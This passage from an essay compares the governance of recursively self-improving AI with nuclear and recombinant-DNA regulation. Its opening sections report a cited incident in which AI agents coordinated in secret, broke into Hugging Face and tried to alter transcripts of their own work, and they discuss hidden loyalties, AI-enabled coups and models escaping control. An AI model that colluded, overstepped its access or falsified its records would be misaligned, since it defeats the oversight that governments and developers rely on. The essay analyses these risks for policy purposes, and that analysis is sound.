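The reverse mistake, overestimating the acceleration, is also possible. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. The report appeared about two weeks before a planned stock-market listing at a target value of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio regards the intelligence explosion as one of the promises that sustain the AI boom. Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence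 that legislators can't tell whether the reported acceleration is partly salesmanship.

An inspector inside the company would learn only what the company knows, and the company may know less as people do less of the research. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. A government that relied on such transcripts could have been misled even if OpenAI had handed over all of them.

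Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that capable states can shape the development of superintelligence because modern systems need so much computing power and electricity that they are hard to hide. Satellites and electricity records can show that a large data center exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running AI systems that do research. An intelligence explosion through software alone would also not require any new buildings.

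The better reply is that governments can require companies to disclose their progress. This has support from people who disagree about much else. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, writers from both camps agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. They called for independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and government staff with the expertise to follow the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a shortage of real-world data to hold back self-improving AI, but they have written that their thesis that AI is a normal technology is more likely to be wrong if companies achieve it.

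According to Chan and colleagues, a government would need to know what share of research AI systems contribute and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient in order to notice the start of an intelligence explosion. To judge whether one was likely, it would also need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labor. They find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used in internal research or don't specify which figures companies must report.

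So the second claim describes the present fairly well but is the easiest of the three to make false. Companies already collect much of this information for their own use, and Anthropic has let METR examine some of it. What governments can see depends mainly on what the law requires companies to disclose, at least while the companies still understand their own research.

### Enforcing a decision

The third claim has an older version that doesn't require superhuman AI. Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that each side can check. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive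 inspections of their nuclear forces even though they deeply distrusted each other.

Chan and colleagues make the newer version of the argument, in which AI itself upsets the balance of power. They say checks between states, companies and branches of government work "only while no actor can vastly ...". A country might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and rivals who expected this might attack first. People with secret access to a frontier system might use it to influence the officials who were supposed to restrain them.

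That last possibility depends on how persuasive AI can become. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticize tests in which people who agree give up nothing, or only a £20 bonus that goes to charity. They are right that such tests are weak evidence of whether a minister would betray a government. But a company trying to delay a regulation doesn't need a betrayal, because an official can usually find respectable reasons to wait.

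*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how enforcement could fail. Barnett, who presented the paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. "Dangerous" models here include those that could automate the research leading to something worse. The paper starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into data centers they can monitor, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and inspect one another. It then examines what could make the plan unworkable.

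| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Too many untracked chips; chip production spreads to more places | Operators learn to fool the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods that need less computing power | Training spreads over many small sites; research limits fail | |
| Dangerous models | A company builds one; its weights get out; one survives on its own | | |
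| Politics | | Society depends on AI; relations between states change | Company lobbying; states refuse inspection; weak deterrence |

Most of the irreversible items involve knowledge and software. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but afterward a handful can run it. The files for the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. No one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone.

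Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on computing power. Published estimates suggest that they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 in a little over six years. At the high rate, it would take about 20 months to reach that point. Automated AI research would presumably shorten both periods, and would also make limits on research harder to enforce. Governments could keep track of the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them about their work, but that would achieve little once AI systems could do the research instead.

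Until then, though, a state has a great deal of physical power over an AI company. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. A frontier developer has offices, bank accounts, an electricity supplier and executives whom a court can send to prison. Officials can disconnect a data center without being smarter than the model running in it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People can withhold power from a very capable system by limiting its access, monitoring it and fitting automatic shutoffs.

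Kapoor and Narayanan are nevertheless skeptical about chips as a chokepoint. In their 2026 essay, they write that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium and that adversaries can match the frontier within months. But they are answering a different question from Barnett. They ask whether governments can keep a capability from spreading, and governments probably can't for long. Barnett's plan tries to prevent the capability from existing at all by controlling the few places that could produce it first, and chips are far more useful for that.

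The speed with which rivals catch up is also reassuring because, if several companies and countries have similar systems, none can dominate the rest. Chan and colleagues agree that this could help preserve checks on power. But the reassurance weakens as progress accelerates. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a rival four months behind the leader would be missing advances that would take more than three years at today's pace.

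At present the third claim is false for a company within reach of a determined government. It would become true if dangerous models spread beyond the large data centers, or if the government came to depend on the systems it wanted to switch off. Barnett warns that nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be too capable, and therefore wants governments to act early. But this advice would sound equally sensible at any date. Barnett's proposals for now are fairly modest, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what comes later, because controls that have to tighten with every technical advance could give governments permanent power over what people may build, publish and research.

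### Losing power from within

The president, legislature and courts of one country can want different things, and AI could strengthen one against the others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and their ability to refuse is one of the oldest checks on power. AI systems that did the same jobs would remove that check if they obeyed whoever was in charge.

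The three authors worry especially about systems whose builders have secretly made them loyal to one person. An auditor might not detect the loyalty, and systems that design their successors might pass it on. A few people could also get exclusive use of the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons. The authors recommend that companies and governments agree on rules against AI helping with a coup, test systems for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most capable systems.

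*AI 2027* shows how easily this could be mistaken for success. In the better of its two endings, researchers find a way to make superintelligent AI do what its overseers want, and the overseers are a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials. One of the scenario's creators told Lawfare that the committee includes chief executives and the president, and that it ends up in control because it sets the AI systems' goals. The committee happens to use its power mostly well, but elections, courts and legislatures become secondary even though government as a whole does not.

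*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their governments gradually, without a coup and even if AI progress doesn't accelerate. The paper argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. As AI takes over more of this work, states need their citizens less, and voters have to restrain the state without the bargaining power that once supported their votes. Companies and cultures would also become less responsive to people, and the changes in all three would reinforce one another. For example, a state that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters who wanted to restrict them.

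The closest real parallel is perhaps a state that depends on oil revenue. Such states are often less accountable to their citizens, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. This suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a state has before the money arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will keep much of the work. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. Businesses would want this supervision anyway, since poorly controlled systems make too many costly errors. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect competition to take decisions away from people, because a firm or an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a rule requiring human approval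 of every decision would either become a formality or lose out to something less safe, so they favor audits and monitoring instead. These work without a person at every step, but someone has to remain able to understand the results and willing to act on them.

A slower process also leaves more time for political disruption. Leicht expects human-level AI to cause mass white-collar unemployment and sharpen rivalry between states, disrupting politics well before anyone builds superintelligence. Legislatures might then be willing to take drastic action but poorly equipped to do it well. Leicht therefore thinks it is too early to write detailed policies for superintelligence, and would rather focus on the labor market, fair access to AI and the competence of governments. Barnett would start tracking chips now, because it may not be possible later. Their advice differs partly because Leicht assumes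 there will be years between human-level AI and superintelligence, and says that most of the argument does not apply if a rapid intelligence explosion comes first.

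## Atomic energy, 1945 to 1970

Proposals to govern AI by controlling its chips follow the approach governments took with uranium, which had mixed results. The United States passed an atomic energy law within a year of bombing Hiroshima. But the first worldwide limit on nuclear testing came 18 years after the bombing, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 warheads between them.

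In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union on international control, warning that an arms race would otherwise follow the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the first attempts to control the bomb, reports that Bohr's main effect on Roosevelt was to suggest that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They were almost exactly right, as the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and one month after the first American one. But because the project was secret, Congress and the public had no warning they could act on until August 1945.

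### A law within a year

Congress had a bill on atomic energy by October 1945. The military backed it, but many atomic scientists opposed it because they thought it gave the military too much control. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. News of Soviet spies early in 1946 shifted opinion back toward the military, but Congress still passed a version of McMahon's bill. President Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, just under a year after the bombing of Hiroshima.

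The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a five-member civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. The commission also owned every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Buying, selling or exporting more than trivial amounts of mined uranium ore required a license. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could appeal the commission's decisions, ultimately to the president.

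Congress could move this fast largely because the government already owned the industry. The army had built the plants during the war, so no company stood to lose a business, and the fight was over which officials would be in charge. Congress conceded in the act that nobody could yet tell what civilian atomic energy would do to society, and that the law would need revising. Collingridge thought this kind of ignorance made early control impossible. Congress got around it by keeping nearly everything in public hands until it knew more. It significantly rewrote the law in 1954, as the National Academies' *The McMahon Act* notes, and let private companies own reactors.

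### Owning instead of inspecting

An American statute could not bind the Soviet Union. In January 1946 the United Nations set up its own Atomic Energy Commission to work out international controls, and the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, what the United States should propose to it. Their report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

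The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, then gave up. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that making reactor fuel and making bomb material share most of their steps. If nations ran the plants and merely promised not to build bombs, inspectors would have to establish what each operator intended. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also fall behind the technology, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. The job would be so dreary that few good scientists would take it.

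The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant capable of making explosive material. The Authority would do its own research on atomic weapons so that nobody knew more than it did. Nations and companies could still run small research reactors and make medical isotopes under license. Any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to judge the owner's motives. If inspectors suspected a hidden site, the Authority could ask an international court for access.

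The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no great advantage over its neighbors. The seizure would also warn other countries, though the consultants left fairly open how those countries should respond. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the scheme as relying more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

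The whole design depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of uranium and thorium are found only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would have a limited number of places to watch. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

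Some of the consultants' other technical judgments were wrong. They hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs, but other scientists attacked the idea soon after the report came out. They also doubted that anyone would soon reproduce on earth the fusion of light elements that powers the sun. The United States did so in November 1952 with the first hydrogen bomb. Luckily for the consultants, a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so uranium remained a chokepoint.

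### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and changed it. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his June 14 speech to the UN commission, he kept the Authority but asked for fixed penalties for violators and insisted that no great power be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape them.

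Baruch's argument was about response time. Another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but once the Authority had plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," Baruch told the commission. He therefore wanted governments to agree in advance on the punishment for offenses such as possessing a bomb or interfering with the Authority's work. People now propose similar pre-set triggers for AI, for much the same reason.

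Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that began with disarmament.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns them, and all uranium mines | An international authority owns or manages them; private firms may mine | Nations keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at some late stage | The United States gives them up once controls work | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
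| Violations | Other countries see the alarm and respond | Penalties fixed in advance | Each country punishes offenders under its own law |
| Veto | Not settled | Cannot protect a violator | Applies throughout |

The UN commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* story that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reprints. Shortly before the vote, *Time* had reported that Baruch wanted Gromyko's agreement within three days, and that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked this inflexibility. The vote meant little, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

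### Why the plan failed

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of the world's uranium, during which the United States would keep its bombs and go on making more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its ore deposits, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would instead have stripped the United States of its bombs before anyone had shown that controls worked, while the American army was demobilizing and Soviet troops were still in the middle of Europe.

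The veto took up much of the public argument but was probably the least important issue. As Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other countries could start one without the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public and could no longer compromise on it. For Moscow, the veto was also part of a larger problem, that it was certain to be outvoted. In a debate summarized in a document from the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called the proposed agency an international trust that the United States would dominate.

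Better diplomacy could not have removed one reason for distrust, which was that inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was overdetermined, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it. By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

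If that is right, the episode offers little evidence about whether international ownership would have worked, since nobody tried it. It offers more about timing, because the proposals needed one country to give up a lead it expected to keep for years and another to stop just short of catching up.

### What governments could agree on later

The treaties that did come into force were far more modest. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no inspectors and no penalties. Each government watches the others with its own instruments and can withdraw on three months' notice. The negotiators had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but an underground explosion was then hard to tell from an earthquake without visiting the site. The Soviet Union offered two or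 three visits a year and the United States wanted at least seven, so the negotiators left underground tests out. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. They compare a country's records with what they measure on site, and use seals and cameras between visits. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

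The Non-Proliferation Treaty set up a system close to the one that Barnard and colleagues had rejected, with nations running the plants and inspectors checking on them. Their doubts were partly justified. Iraq had signed the treaty and still ran a secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. But President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and more than forty years later nine did. Besides the treaty, American security guarantees and the high cost of a bomb also kept countries from building one.

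How slow governments were depends on when one starts the clock.

| Measure | In force | After Bohr's memorandum (July 1944) | After Hiroshima (August 1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | August 1946 | 2 years 1 month | 1 year |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | 19 years 3 months | 18 years 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | 25 years 8 months | 24 years 7 months |

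The response lag for domestic law was about a year from the first public warning, or 17 months if measured to January 1947, when the new commission took over the plants. For the treaties it was roughly 18 and 25 years. The lag for the test ban shrinks to nine years and seven months if measured from March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But neither treaty did what the 1946 plans were meant to do, and international ownership of bomb material has never been established.

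### What made control possible

The scarcity of nuclear material helped governments control atomic energy, though less than one might expect. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, claimed that a trust the Americans and British had set up to buy ore controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. He therefore thought the Soviet Union was perhaps twenty years from a bomb, but it found ore in eastern Europe and Central Asia and had a bomb within four years. Restricting material worked much better on private firms, which could not legally own it, and on smaller countries, which had to buy reactors and fuel from suppliers who could set conditions.

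The plants were also hard to hide. The enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. Barnard and colleagues thought a government might conceal any one step from mine to bomb, but not the whole effort. Tests were even easier to detect. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet explosion within days, although many officials had been so sure of the American lead that they opposed building a detection system.

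The 1963 test ban suggests that detectability mattered most in determining which tests states would give up. Its signatories banned the tests they could monitor from outside each other's territory and kept underground tests, which would have required inspectors. An AI model that a company keeps for internal use leaves no trace comparable to the radioactive debris from an atmospheric test.

The small number of parties that had to agree also helped. Three governments negotiated the test ban, and the treaty worked even though France and China refused to sign. Each of the three governments had controlled its own weapons program from the start, so it could keep a promise to stop testing in the air by giving the order.

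### What control left out

Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, as diplomats were finishing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers did not agree to limit their strategic weapons until the Moscow agreements of 1972, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* welcomed as a first step. Until then, governments had restricted who could have the bomb and where they could test it, but not how many the existing powers could build.

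Secrecy also kept most of the people responsible for the atomic arsenal from knowing basic facts about it. In January 1946 American military planners assumed they would have 196 atomic bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. Bush, Conant and others who thought the Soviet Union would soon catch up could not argue the point openly, while Groves could win most arguments by implying that his critics had not seen the secret evidence. The public had even less information, and by October 1947 about 60% of Americans believed the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity, almost two years before its first test.

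The 1946 act gave this secrecy a permanent legal basis by restricting information about weapons and fissionable material by default. Congress created a joint committee to oversee the commission, and its members saw far more than other legislators, but voters had to take their word for most of it. Civilian control of the weapons also weakened without much public debate. The commission kept the bombs at first, but from Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces took custody of nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, although the 1954 rewrite had left the section on custody much as it was. Only the president could authorize their use, and the act never set rules for that decision.

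## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1980

Secrecy kept most Americans out of the debate over atomic weapons. A generation later, biologists publicly warned about the dangers of their own experiments before the work had harmed anyone. They voluntarily paused some of it, and within three years the US government had detailed safety rules without Congress passing a law.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different sources. They cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA, insert a gene from another organism, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. Scientists feared that an escaped strain might spread antibiotic resistance, produce a toxin or carry cancer genes into people.

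### From a warning to a pause

The first warning came in June 1971, when Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, and the virus caused tumors in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted colleagues and, in the fall, postponed that part of the experiment.

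Few laboratories could do such work before, but by 1973 it had become much easier. That June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it possible to join DNA from almost any two organisms. By one account, Boyer had promised his collaborator Stanley Cohen not to discuss their unpublished work. The morning after Boyer's talk, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and they published their letter in *Science*. They knew about the danger because biologists build their reputations by announcing results. An AI company that found a much faster way to automate research would have good reason to keep it secret.

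Baltimore (2022), an MIT biologist who helped organize the response, recalled that the Academy was slow to act and that Berg started the effort by calling a few people. Berg's group met for a day in April 1974. In July, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the bacterial loops. The signers conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

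The moratorium lasted seven months. Nobody had the power to enforce it, but according to *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), every laboratory observed it.

### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide whether and how the work could resume. Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the July letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without strict rules. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge, asked whether anyone there believed the work carried no hazard at all. He also promoted biological containment, the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This gave researchers a way to restart blocked experiments without relying only on sealed rooms.

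On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what would happen if someone got hurt. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the rules, since laboratories are workplaces. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

The organizers stayed up that night to write a statement saying that most of the work should resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk. Berg preferred to avoid formal votes in the morning, but the participants pressed for them. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. The next day a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, adopted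 the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the guidelines worked

In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar statement. They banned some experiments and set levels of physical and biological containment for the rest. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four physical levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some steps, and P3 required air to flow inward through the whole laboratory. At P4, scientists used glove ports to handle experiments inside airtight cabinets.

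Biological containment had three levels. The lowest, EK1, used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher two, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and submit evidence to NIH that it would not survive outside the laboratory.

NIH enforced the guidelines, which were not law, through its grants, and a biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work there. Because NIH paid for most of the research, nearly every academic biologist had to comply. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the work they funded. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's objection that an agency could not properly regulate research it also paid for. The rules did not cover private companies,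 although most chose to follow them.

The NIH also saved time by working through grants. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who later wrote the 1991 history, issued the guidelines before the agency finished its environmental impact statement in October 1977. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued over the delay.

| Measure | Date | Months after the Gordon Conference | Who had to comply |
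|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | July 1974 | 13 | Nobody, formally |
| Interim rules | February 1975 | 20 | Federally supported laboratories |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | 36 | Laboratories with NIH funding, then other federal funding |
| Cambridge ordinance | February 1977 | 44 | Institutions in one city |
| Federal statute | Never | | |

The full guidelines took three years, or five if measured from Pollack's call. Either is well below the average time OSHA takes to issue a single standard.

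### Cambridge and Congress

On the day NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised hearing on whether to ban the research at Harvard and MIT. At a second meeting, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Talbot reports that none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA.

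After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board unanimously recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few additional restrictions. The council made the recommendations law in February 1977, after rejecting a total ban proposed by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay to research at seven months, about as long as the scientists' own moratorium. Lay people had needed only a few months to learn a new and highly technical subject well enough to regulate it, though they had the NIH guidelines to start from.

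Congress tried to extend the rules to private industry, as President Ford's interagency committee had recommended. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, ranging from a total moratorium to a licensing system, and four subcommittees heard more than 100 witnesses. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that one major bill in each chamber got through committee but neither reached the floor. Members disagreed over how far to trust scientists and whether federal rules should override local ones. Berg later said that the prospect of commercial products ended interest in a ban.

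New evidence probably also made a law seem less urgent. In June 1977, while Congress was still holding hearings, experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. NIH still took 18 months to relax the guidelines, slightly longer than it had taken to write them after Asilomar. The December 1978 version lowered containment levels, exempted the safest experiments and added outsiders to the national and local committees.

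It also included a procedure for changing the rules, and from then on NIH revised them about every three months. In July 1981 NIH exempted most research with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. Rules that officials can revise quickly are better suited to a fast-moving technology, but NIH mostly used the procedure to loosen its rules. Nobody tested whether it could have tightened them as quickly over researchers' objections.

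### Did the scientists restrain themselves?

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can spot a danger early and hold back voluntarily. Grace (2015) set out to test that story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and much of it holds up. Respected scientists warned about their own promising work, and rivals kept to a moratorium that no one could enforce. Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the issue themselves and had something to lose. The AI company employees who signed a letter in 2026 about their own industry had the same advantage.

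But the signers gave up little. They kept the list of postponed experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and everyone expected a conference within months. The scientists also had reason to fear lawsuits and outside regulation if they did nothing. After Asilomar, NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. This history shows that voluntary restraint can work for a few months and that a dominant funder can make it last. Governments have no comparable leverage over frontier AI developers, which fund their research mostly with private money.

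The hazard also turned out to be close to nonexistent, so the precautions were never really tested. Grace doubts that they would have been enough against an extreme danger. If organisms escape about once a month, procedures that halve the chance of escape would halve the harm from a germ that causes stomach aches, but would delay the escape of one that destroys civilization by only about a month. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers had believed. Berg, Watson and others noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not.

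The scientists may still have been right to worry. A small chance of catastrophe can justify a pause, and Grace found no strong argument for safety that they should obviously have seen in 1975. But we can learn little from the episode about whether they would have stopped for years if the evidence had got worse. Some at Asilomar believed that nobody should ever constrain science.

Few people made the decisions. Berg picked the participants, and the organizers wrote the statement overnight and edited it again after the vote. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter calling for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed it. Boyer and Cohen later complained that people there were afraid to disagree. Berg answers that more than a tenth of those present were journalists, who were free to report everything once the meeting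 ended. Their presence made the process more open but gave the public no vote. The Cambridge council's process was more democratic and reached much the same conclusion.

Commercial stakes were still low, and Berg has written that the model would work less well for disputes involving economic self-interest or deep ethical disagreement. But money was already a factor in 1975. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that a few weeks before the conference Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key technique. If this had become public, the scientists' wish to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

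Companies followed the guidelines once they entered the field, and Grace finds they did so more rigorously than most universities, since they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. But NIH set up its formal scheme for voluntary compliance in January 1980, the same month it relaxed the rules for many K-12 experiments, so the firms were agreeing to rules that were becoming easier to follow. Cambridge did not rely on voluntary compliance and extended its ordinance to companies in 1981. "You cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves," one councilor said, in The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

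Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological weapons. Berg defends this by saying that these problems were distant, while the planned experiments needed an answer at once. That seems fair for human genetic engineering but not for weapons. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons program, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the 1972 international convention, which the Soviet Union had signed, already covered it.

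### The anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents attended a new meeting at Asilomar on the future of biotechnology. They included social scientists, activists and artists as well as biologists. Because they had so many interests and no single urgent question, they did not try to reach one agreement. The organizers instead published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. One condemned biological weapons, the subject Baltimore had excluded. Another proposed governance for AI in biology, including tiers of data access modeled on the laboratory containment levels.

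Critics objected to the precedent itself. During the meeting, civil society groups and academics signed an open statement disputing its democratic legitimacy. GMWatch published the statement in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), under a headline saying that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves. Cobb, a historian of genetics who attended, concluded that societies should argue about a technology before it is commercialized, and he thinks that moment has passed for today's AI.

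One working group discussed a recent failure of voluntary restraint. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, had left out the sequences of viruses that infect people. Within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the resulting model online, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

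## Encryption software in the 1990s

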